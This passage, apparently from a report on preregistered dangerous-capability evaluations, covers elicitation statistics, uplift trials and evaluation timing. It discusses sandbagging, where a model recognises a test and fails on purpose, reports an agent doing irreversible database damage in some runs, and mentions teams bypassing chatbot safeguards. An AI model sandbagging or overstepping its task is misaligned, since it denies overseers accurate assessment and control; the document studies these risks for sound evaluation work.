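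### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose engineers write 20 prompts that are all equally good. With each of them, the model has a 30% chance of solving any given task. The engineers score every prompt on the same 50 tasks and keep the best one. The standard deviation of a single score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will appear to score about 42%, which is 12 points too high. If the threshold is 40%, the engineers will probably report that the model has crossed it.

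If they now run the winner on 50 held-out tasks, its expected score is 30%, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over. The new score will still vary by about 6.5 points in either direction, but it is no longer biased upwards.

Real prompts resemble one another and are scored on the same tasks, so their errors are partly correlated, and choosing the best prompt once usually inflates the score less than in this example. Repeated selection can make the inflation large again. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep each version that scored better. When the loops reused the same 16 items, final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for 256 items. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average error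 in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

A small practice set can also lead an evaluator to underestimate what a model can do. With 16 items, the winning instruction's true advantage over its rivals was only 1–51% of its apparent advantage, so the loops often chose almost at random. An evaluator that tunes on too few tasks may discard its best prompt and carry a mediocre one into the held-out test, which will then give an unbiased score for that mediocre prompt.

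### Planned looks and error budgets

Medical researchers have long combined flexibility with a fixed plan in adaptive trials. They look at interim results at planned points and may stop early, drop a weak treatment or recruit more patients, under rules set in the protocol. An independent committee often reviews the interim data so that the people running the trial don't see it. Each look adds to the chance of a false positive. If researchers test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced looks and stop at the first significant result, that chance is about 14%. Researchers therefore divide a total false-positive chance of 5% among the looks.

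In Heron's case, the error to limit is false reassurance. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a 10% success rate but would like a second chance if Heron succeeds once. It allots about half of the 5% to each look:

- It first runs 36 held-out networks. If Heron fails on all of them, it rules out the 10% rate. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass this way 2.3% of the time.
- If Heron succeeds exactly once, the evaluator runs another 18 networks and rules out the 10% rate if Heron fails on all of those. A model with a true rate of 10% has at most one success in 54 networks 2.4% of the time.

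The total risk stays below 5%, but with a second chance the evaluator needs 36 straight failures, rather than the 29 needed with a single planned look.

Newer methods let the evaluator look after every network. One of them treats the evidence as a gambler's stake that starts at 1. After *f* failures and *s* successes, the stake is

*W* = (0.98/0.90)^*f* × (0.02/0.10)^*s*

Here 10% is the success rate to rule out, and 2% is the evaluator's registered guess at the true rate. If the true rate is 10%, the bets are fair, and the chance that *W* ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop whenever *W* reaches 20 and rule out 10% with 95% confidence. This takes 36 networks with no successes, 56 with one and 75 with two. The evaluator can repeat the calculation for every possible rate, and the rates not yet ruled out form a confidence interval that is valid whenever the evaluator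 stops.

The formula assumes a fixed set-up and fresh tasks, and elicitation breaks both assumptions. Suppose Heron never succeeds with the first scaffold but would succeed 30% of the time with one that the engineers build in the third week. If the evaluator counts from the first day, 36 early failures take *W* past 20, and the evaluator rules out a 10% success rate even though the later scaffold would achieve 30%. The guarantee covers only the set-up that produced the failures. Hu and Tang similarly note that a test of this kind for accepting changes to prompts loses its error guarantee if the tester chooses the best of several candidates before testing or reuses the tasks. The evaluator should therefore freeze the set-up before starting to count on held-out networks, and restart the count if the set-up or model version changes.

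### An asymmetric rule

An evaluator can use sequential statistics to decide when it has enough data on a frozen set-up, but not to decide when its engineers have tried hard enough to improve that set-up. It could deal with this by adopting a one-sided rule under which it may always increase elicitation effort beyond the registered minimum, must report every higher score, and may not stop merely because the current score is below the threshold. Under this rule, Heron's evaluator could not have led its report with one success in forty attempts and left the four successes at 60 million tokens for an appendix.

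The rule treats success and failure differently because one break-in counts no matter how many prompts failed before it, while a failure may only mean that the engineers missed the set-up that works. It also prevents a developer that would gain from a low score from benefiting by ending the search early.

If every score that reached the 40% threshold triggered the full safeguards, the evaluator could raise a false alarm about almost any model by writing enough prompts. In the example of 20 equal prompts, a single prompt would reach the threshold by luck about 8% of the time, and at least one of 20 independent scores would reach it 83% of the time. Testing the highest-scoring prompt on 50 held-out tasks reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 8%, and using 200 tasks reduces it to about 0.2%. The evaluator should therefore report each higher score at once but use the held-out result to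 decide whether to apply the full safeguards, perhaps with provisional restrictions in the meantime.

False alarms are still possible. If Heron's true success rate is 2%, the evaluator would fail to clear it 27% of the time under the plan with 36 and then 18 networks. That figure rises to 61% if the engineers freeze three different set-ups, each tested on fresh networks, and Heron must pass with all three. A careful evaluator would therefore be more likely than a lazy one to hold up a safe model, which gives developers a reason to hire lazy evaluators. Registering a minimum level of effort limits this problem, as does building more networks.

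A higher score can also reflect something other than ability. In one of Xu and Chen's studies, prompt search raised a model's accuracy on questions about ageing from 20% to 54%, but a program that always gave the most common answer would also have scored 54%. Comparing the model with this program revealed the problem. Testing on held-out questions did not, because the same strategy worked on them too. The risk is lower for Heron's evaluator, because a model can't retrieve a planted file by guessing, but an assessment that uses multiple-choice questions should register such a comparison.

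Cost is the harder objection. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used, with no plateau. Suppose each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points to Heron's success rate, and at 50 million tokens it is 20 points below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take 5 billion tokens per attempt. At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, a criminal group would pay $10,000 to attack one company once, while the evaluator would pay $540,000 to try 54 networks once each. Without a limit, the rule could require the evaluator to keep testing until its money ran out.

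So the rule needs other permitted reasons to stop. The evaluator can stop when the registered effort is complete and the scores have levelled off, or when each attempt has cost as much as the attackers in the threat model could afford. If it has to stop earlier with the score still rising, it should report a lower bound, and the developer should not treat the model as cleared. A registration for Heron might read:

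| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Practice tasks | 12 networks, open to the engineers throughout |
| Held-out tasks | 54 networks, sealed until the engineers freeze a set-up |
| Methods | Prompt rewriting, at least two scaffolds, further training on hacking tasks |
| Minimum effort | 20 engineer-days; 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Permission to stop searching | Minimum effort complete, and neither the last five engineer-days nor a doubling of the token budget has led to another solved practice network; or each attempt has cost $10,000 |
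| Higher scores | Reported within a day; provisional restrictions until the held-out test |
| Budget exhausted while scores rise | Report a lower bound; restrictions apply |

The $10,000 limit would need regular review, since the same money buys more tokens as prices fall. The asymmetric rule also makes scores from different models hard to compare, because the engineers may have worked longer on one than on another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. Heron's evaluator could run this comparison alongside the open-ended search and keep the two sets of results separate.

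### Counting every attempt

An evaluator can undermine any of these rules by leaving attempts out of the record. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) introduces the Discovery Certification Protocol for auditing claims made for AI research agents. An agent might run 87 experiments and produce a good program, but a similar agent might have written an equally good one without any experiments. Under the protocol, auditors check the result on sealed data and then give fresh agents the same starting information, tools and budget, without the first agent's history or any new measurements. If any of them reaches the same score by any valid method, the claim fails. An optional test compares agents that get true experimental feedback with agents that get uninformative replies.

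The people making the claim register the model, budgets, selection and stopping rules, and statistics before the first run. Every attempt that starts stays in the ledger, even if it times out or produces nothing usable. Each audit also has an error budget set in advance. In two of the audits, Ning and colleagues divided a 5% budget among seven statistical checks, with 1% for the attempts to match the result. None of the 96 fresh agents matched it in either audit, which gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 4.7%, on the chance that another would. Heron's evaluator would use the same formula for a run of failures, but with 95% confidence instead of 99%.

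Under this protocol, as under the rule above, a single success settles the matter, while a reassuring result needs many failures. Ning and colleagues calculate that if each attempt had a 1% chance of matching a result, there would be a 38% chance that all 96 attempts failed. They also run control attempts that should succeed. In one audit, the agent received the best answer and had to submit it correctly. Such controls catch broken tools, and Heron's evaluator could add a few networks that Heron should certainly be able to solve. But in the audits that used real data, the control task was only to copy a marker from a file, which shows that the agent could read and write files but not how well it searched.

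The bound requires independent attempts from one unchanging procedure. If the procedure is to pick the best of 20 prompts, then writing, scoring and choosing the prompts together count as one attempt. This solves the problem of learning during elicitation, but the evaluator has to repeat the entire search dozens of times, carrying no memory from one search to the next. Automated agents can do that cheaply (one of the audits took 504 sessions and cost $61). Two engineers who have spent ten days on Heron can't forget what they learned and start again, so the ledger and the controls are more useful than the bound for human-led elicitation. The protocol's independence also has not yet had a real test, because Ning and colleagues collected and checked the records themselves and no outside authority countersigned them.

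### A minor deviation that downgraded a whole study

Xu and Chen's fourth study shows how a strict rule on deviations can fail to work as intended. They wanted to know whether searching on a set of questions where 80% have the same answer produces prompts that neglect the rarer answer. Their plan required them to compute a digital fingerprint of every request to the models and to log the full lists before scoring the winning prompts on any new question. They saved each request and its fingerprint before sending it, but did not log the lists in advance. They disclosed this in a dated note at the time and didn't class it as a deviation.

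After the researchers had read all the results, an independent review using the AI tool Codex found that their own rules did class it as a deviation, and that any recorded deviation made every claim in the study descriptive rather than confirmatory. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers were unchanged, but the 5 of 12 claims that had met their registered criteria lost their confirmatory status.

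Xu and Chen deserve credit for applying a rule that made them give up their own findings. They acknowledge that they chose the stricter reading after seeing the results, which is the kind of choice preregistration exists to prevent. The same rule would be a poor one for a dangerous capability assessment, because a developer faced with a confirmed finding of danger could look for a missing fingerprint and have the finding downgraded to a description. It would be safer to let a deviation weaken only conclusions that the model is safe, and to let a finding of danger stand unless the deviation could have produced the model's success.

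### When the declared effort finds nothing

A large search can fail because it cannot change the setting that causes the failure. In two of Xu and Chen's searches, the starting set-up cut off a model's answers after 64 tokens, while it was still reasoning. GEPA could rewrite the prompt but could not raise the limit, and all 975 of its proposals in each search scored zero. With reasoning switched off, a limit of 1,500 tokens and an empty prompt, the same model scored 20% on the same kind of questions. An evaluator that had registered "at least 900 prompts" would have met its commitment in both searches.

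Sandbagging is harder to catch because the cause may lie in the model itself. The statistical bounds hold only if a model with a 10% success rate succeeds on about one test task in ten. A model that recognises a test and fails on purpose can fail on all 29 networks whatever its ability, and the evaluator will calculate a bound that looks correct. The model could also hold its score steady as the budget grows, which would satisfy a rule that lets the engineers stop at a plateau. Better prompts may not help if the model is choosing to fail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model may have noticed this even if it never mentions it.

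The evaluator can register some countermeasures against sandbagging, such as removing signs that the networks are artificial, including easier tasks on which failure would be suspicious, and training Heron further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. A jump that carries over to held-out tasks would show that the earlier score was too low, either because Heron was sandbagging or because it lacked practice. If the score doesn't change, Heron may be unable to do the tasks, or the training may have failed to stop the sandbagging. The evaluator can't tell which from the scores alone, so the registration should limit any reassuring conclusion to the methods it lists and include the absence of sandbagging among the assumptions the developer must justify with other evidence.

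## Registered plans for human uplift trials

Engineers do the elicitation in the tests described so far, but in a human uplift trial the participants do it, so the result depends partly on how well they use the model. Most evaluators randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, as medical researchers assign patients to a drug or a placebo, so they can use much of what medicine has learned about registering trials.

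*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running human uplift trials. One difficulty was that people in the control group can easily get the treatment, since anyone can open a chatbot. Another was that people keep getting better at using AI. One interviewee complained that researchers confuse how well people can use a model now with how well they might use it in a few years, which safety decisions often depend on. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons.

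Developers seldom publish these trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven developers, lists one only for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's 2024 study and the disputed correction

An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while students with GPT-4 used the ordinary one. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. Outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

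On a ten-point scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

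That conclusion depended on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, so the threshold fell to 0.1% if it counted all 50 combinations. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

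Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction had hidden a worrying result. In his view, the correction suits a search through many unrelated comparisons, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He called for a larger study with a single preregistered test. Walsh (2024) added in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that with many more participants, the same differences could have been statistically significant even under OpenAI's approach.

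Total accuracy looks like the natural main outcome, but OpenAI's report mentions no preregistration, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have chosen it in advance. Some of Marcus's other evidence shows why statisticians use corrections. He noted that on one task, 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the score OpenAI treated as concerning, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time, and Marcus picked this task after seeing the results for all of them. He also likened the biologists' improvement on all five tasks to five coins landing the same way up, but the results are not independent because the same people did all five tasks.

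If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its primary outcome, and stated whether it would test biologists and students together, it would probably have had to report a significant uplift. If it had registered all 50 comparisons, the result would still have been non-significant, but a reviewer could have objected before the study began. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. When the threshold is corrected to 0.1% for 50 comparisons, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, and that standard methods mainly guard against false alarms.

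Neither plan would have settled whether 0.88 points matters. OpenAI wrote that it was not yet clear how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

### Anthropic's thresholds for a planning trial

Anthropic's threat analysis in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 indicated that the risk would stay acceptable if the model multiplied people's performance by 2.8 or less, and that a factor of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Anthropic considered written plans a much weaker test than real attempts, but applied similar thresholds to them as a precaution.

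Participants in groups of 8–10 each had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every plan contained critical failures.

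The result of 2.53 was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to rule out the capability, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company kept the option of removing them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The system card gives no date for the thresholds, so it does not show whether Anthropic set or published them before the trial.

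A reviewer who saw the thresholds and an estimate of the control group's score in advance might have noticed that the upper threshold of 5 could not be reached. If the control group scores 25%, even perfect plans from the other group give an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also listed an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

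The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the control group's average. If that average had been 22% instead of 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been about 2.9, above the lower threshold. Anthropic reports a spread of ±13 percentage points around both groups' averages. If those figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from a little under 2 to more than 3.5. A registered rule would have to specify whether the estimate or the upper end of its interval must fall below 2.8.

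### What the plan should fix

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering into 33 guidelines. Under these guidelines, researchers should register the full protocol and analysis plan before the trial, keep every version public, and explain any deviations from the plan. Nobody has yet tested whether following the whole set improves trials.

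The largest trial of AI assistance to novices in a physical biology laboratory followed many of these practices before the guidelines came out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

| Item to register | What the guidelines recommend | What Hong and colleagues did |
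|---|---|---|
| Participants | Define them by expertise and experience with AI; fix the exclusions | Adults with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience |
| Comparison group | Same interface, without the AI | Internet access with AI tools blocked |
| Model access | Track how much each person uses the model | Any model from three leading developers, without safety classifiers |
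| Training | Measure familiarity with AI before assigning groups | Four hours on using language models, for both groups |
| Primary outcome | Fix the scoring; if it must change, report both versions | Completing all three core laboratory tasks |
| Sample size | Calculate it for a strict significance threshold | About 150, for a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect |
| Smallest effect of concern | Set a threshold for practical importance before the analysis | Sample planned around a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% |
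| Analysis | Count everyone in the group they were assigned to | The same, with a one-sided test |

The comparison group needs to be defined especially carefully because search engines increasingly include AI answers. Anthropic measured risk against what people could achieve with 2023 tools, while Hong and colleagues used the 2025 internet with the AI parts blocked.

Participants' access to a model and their skill in using it can affect a trial's results as much as the model itself. In a RAND study of attack planning that Walsh describes, some teams struggled to bypass the chatbots' safeguards. Partway through, the researchers therefore added a team with long experience of language models, which scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. A registered plan could include such a team from the start, or give everyone a model without safeguards.

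The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could mislead a young field. That makes sense for a claim that AI raises office workers' productivity, but it is a poor fit for tests of danger because a stricter threshold, like a correction for multiple comparisons, can hide a real danger. With the 75 people per group that Hong and colleagues planned, a 0.5% threshold would have cut the chance of detecting the expected effect from 90% to about 63%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends keeping the 5% threshold and recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. It also suggests reporting results both with and without any correction for multiple comparisons.

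### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks used separate, non-pathogenic materials to model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first task was a pipetting exercise, the next three were the core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the last was measuring RNA. Participants got goals but no protocols, so they had to find the methods themselves.

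Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public registry, before participants began. They registered a separate statistical plan after the trial started but before the analysts knew which group each participant was in. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body. The researchers consulted it on the trial's design but gave it no authority over the design.

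Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The registered secondary outcomes were success on each task after the pipetting exercise.

| Outcome | AI group minus internet group, in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary: all three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
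| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was significant. For growing cells, the difference became significant when the researchers included only people who had attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The plan had already made the analysis of all 153 people the primary one. Without that commitment, a critic of AI companies might have emphasized the subgroup result, while a company might have emphasized the result for all participants.

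The researchers disclosed several changes. They replaced the registered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers because few people had succeeded. On the second day they added an easier pipetting standard so that more people could move on, and they relaxed one requirement for the DNA task before anyone submitted a sample. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure because participants had received too little material to make more.

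The last change affected the primary outcome. The researchers made it before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new cut-off to favour either side. But a lower cut-off can still widen or narrow the gap between groups by chance. Reporting both versions, as the guidelines require, would let readers check whether it did.

### What the null result leaves open

The researchers had planned for AI to raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The trial rules out a gain that large, because the interval for the difference extends only to 6.9 points. But the planned effect was also a 2.15-fold increase, which the trial doesn't rule out, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. Whether the null result excludes the planned effect therefore depends on whether that effect is expressed as a difference or a ratio. A registration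 should state the smallest effect of concern in one of these forms and explain why that measure fits the threat.

The two measures differ because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. If that were the true rate, a trial would need about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. A plan could allow for this by checking the combined success rate partway through, without separating the groups, and extending the trial if the rate is too low.

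Exploratory results suggested a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps within a task build on one another, so this is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that model after the trial, but a later trial could register progress through the steps as its primary outcome, so that its result would not depend on the few participants who finish a task.

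The participants may also have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial measured what novices could do in eight weeks, after four hours of training, with the models available in mid-2025. Two of those models became available only after the trial had begun.

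## Registering plans for models that change quickly

The novices in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. By the time the results came out in early 2026, developers had released newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A careful plan takes time to write and carry out, so an evaluator can get a precise answer about a model that its developer has already replaced.

### The gap between tested and available models

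*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this gap in academic papers that evaluated language models for uses such as medicine, law and coding. The study scored the models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 has 150 points, and compared each paper's model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. Across 12,668 papers the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. However, most papers do not include test dates, so the researchers had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

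Some of the gap is temporal lag, meaning that stronger models have come out since the tested one. The rest is mainly tier lag, where researchers test a cheaper model when the same family includes a stronger one. An evaluator can avoid tier lag by registering the strongest version it can get.

Medical research shows a similar delay. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average gap between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updated. The 22 trials of current families were no further behind than other kinds of study, which suggests that the choice of model mattered more than the length of the trial. The paper proposes that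 researchers register the newest model available or design the trial so that they can replace the model partway through. The laboratory trial came close to the second option, since participants could switch to models released after it began.

A developer that tests its own model before release avoids most of this lag, but it has little time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's latest time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year and by about a fifth in four weeks. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

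Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Such a score depends on who the judges are. A registered plan for open-ended tasks should therefore name the judges, set the marking standard and state whether the judges will know which answers came from a model.

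### Short windows and late checkpoints

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less in 2025. It also reports that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build custom scaffolds or rerun failed tests.

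A registered minimum makes such a shortage of time visible. Heron's plan calls for 20 engineer-days of elicitation, which would take two engineers ten working days. In a one-week window they would finish only half, so the evaluator could not clear the model and the developer would have a reason to offer more time. Without the minimum, a short window makes a low score more likely.

Longer testing windows also have a drawback. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in 20 working days that the tested version no longer represents the released one. Developers save successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator that waits for the final checkpoint may have only days left to test it, and will miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the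 final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

Developers have begun to offer evaluators longer access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes commitments that frontier companies made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, although *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of what the company's chief executive pledged.

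An embedded evaluator could register a plan weeks before the final checkpoint exists. But it might see the developer's internal scores throughout training, which would make it harder to show that the plan came before the results. Each registration would have to list the results the evaluator had already seen.

### One protocol for many models

A standing protocol is a plan that an evaluator registers once and reuses for each new model, adding a short entry with the model's version, the dates and any changes. The evaluator then does most of the writing outside the testing window. Reusing the plan also makes it harder to relax a rule for one awkward model, because the same rule applied to earlier models.

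Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models through one protocol. The models acted as agents in simulated company databases, with 20 tasks in which they could do damage, meaning an irreversible change outside what the task allowed. A program detected damage by comparing the database before and after each run. Khurdi developed the test on four models, registered the criteria, and then ran three held-out models, which had never been run on the test software. If Khurdi had repaired the software after a held-out model's run, that model would no longer have counted as held out.

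Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also went through the protocol, but the registration had assigned frontier models to a separate exploratory pass, so their runs did not count towards the confirmatory results. Opus did damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the damage 84% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Evaluators who are short of time should therefore be wary of running each task only once.

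Khurdi's plan required at least eight damaging combinations of model and task to confirm how often a single run misses damage. The held-out models produced only five, so Khurdi reported the figure as descriptive and declined to add weak models to reach eight. The plan also called for a "pooled" miss rate above 50%, without saying how to pool. Khurdi reported both 57.5%, which gives each combination equal weight, and 49.4%, which weights combinations by their number of damaging runs. An evaluator could catch this kind of ambiguity by testing the analysis on invented results before registering it.

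The rule that frontier results stay exploratory prevented Khurdi from using two prominent models to strengthen a weak statistic. It would be a bad rule for a dangerous capability assessment, because a developer could dismiss a break-in by its newest model as exploratory. Heron should be the held-out model, and its results should be confirmatory from the start. If the software needs a repair, the evaluator can't discard Heron the way a researcher might discard one of several interchangeable models. The evaluator would have to disclose the repair and rerun the affected tests on fresh networks.

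Most repairs can happen earlier, in a rehearsal on the developer's previous model. A rehearsal also gives a baseline score and reveals how long each stage takes. It can't show that the effort will be enough for Heron, because a more capable model gets further into an attack and may reach a token limit that never affected the old one.

### Which version counts, and when to test again

Heron's evaluator receives a near-final version three weeks before launch and the release version four days before. It could register a rule that the engineers develop their set-up on the near-final version, while the 54 held-out networks stay sealed until the release version arrives. Before opening them, the evaluator would run both versions on the practice networks with the same set-up. If the release version did noticeably worse, the cause might be a prompt that no longer suited it or a new tendency to refuse,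 and the evaluator would have to investigate before relying on a low held-out score.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a firmer rule. A developer would file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The hash settles which version counts. Applied strictly, the rule would restart the clock after even a trivial change, so the post also considers counting from a checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar". Someone would then have to define similarity in advance.

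Under the same proposal, a model family needs testing as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Evaluators could also register other triggers for retesting, such as a new tool, a better scaffold or the passing of a fixed number of months. A new model name is not a reliable trigger, since the more capable later version of Claude Mythos Preview kept the same name.

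Not every retest has to be a full assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators might need only to query the model after a minor update, but would get limited access to its internal workings after a significant jump in ability and full access after a step change. However, developers benefit from calling an update minor. The decision could instead depend on a quick automated test, but the test would miss some dangerous models. If a model had a 10% chance of success on each of Heron's 12 practice networks, it would fail on all of them 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Success on the quick test can therefore trigger the full assessment, but failure isn't enough to exempt a model that might be much more capable than its predecessor.

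Plans also need a retest trigger for falling token prices, which can make a clearance out of date even when nobody has changed the model. Heron's plan lets the evaluator stop at the attackers' assumed budget of $10,000 per attempt, which buys 5 billion tokens at $2 per million. Suppose Heron succeeds 2% of the time with that budget, the evaluator clears it against the 10% line, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 percentage points to its success rate. Heron would reach the line with 6.3 times as many tokens, which the attackers could afford once the price fell to about 32 cents per million. The evaluator can register the budget in both dollars and tokens, with the date and price used to convert them, and retest when the price falls to the calculated level.

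### Registering before a model comes out

A researcher can privately try hundreds of prompts on a released language model and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

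They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 reviews of scientific papers as written by humans or AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so the true share written by AI was presumably zero. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had received diet advice in between, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time. The team tried 11 configurations, which varied the instructions, examples, randomness settings and number of items per request. Some included leading hints, such as describing the second day as a follow-up with healthier food.

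Thomas and colleagues ran the configurations on 14 earlier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and registered the protocol on March 25, 2026. Six eligible models followed. Grok 4.20 came out six days after registration and supplied the confirmatory result. The other five were exploratory follow-ups: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
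|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in about 50% of pairs |
| Result counted as a false effect | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False effects that carried over to the next model, all 20 models | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| 95% interval for that rate | 12.5–46.5% | 16.3–41.8% |
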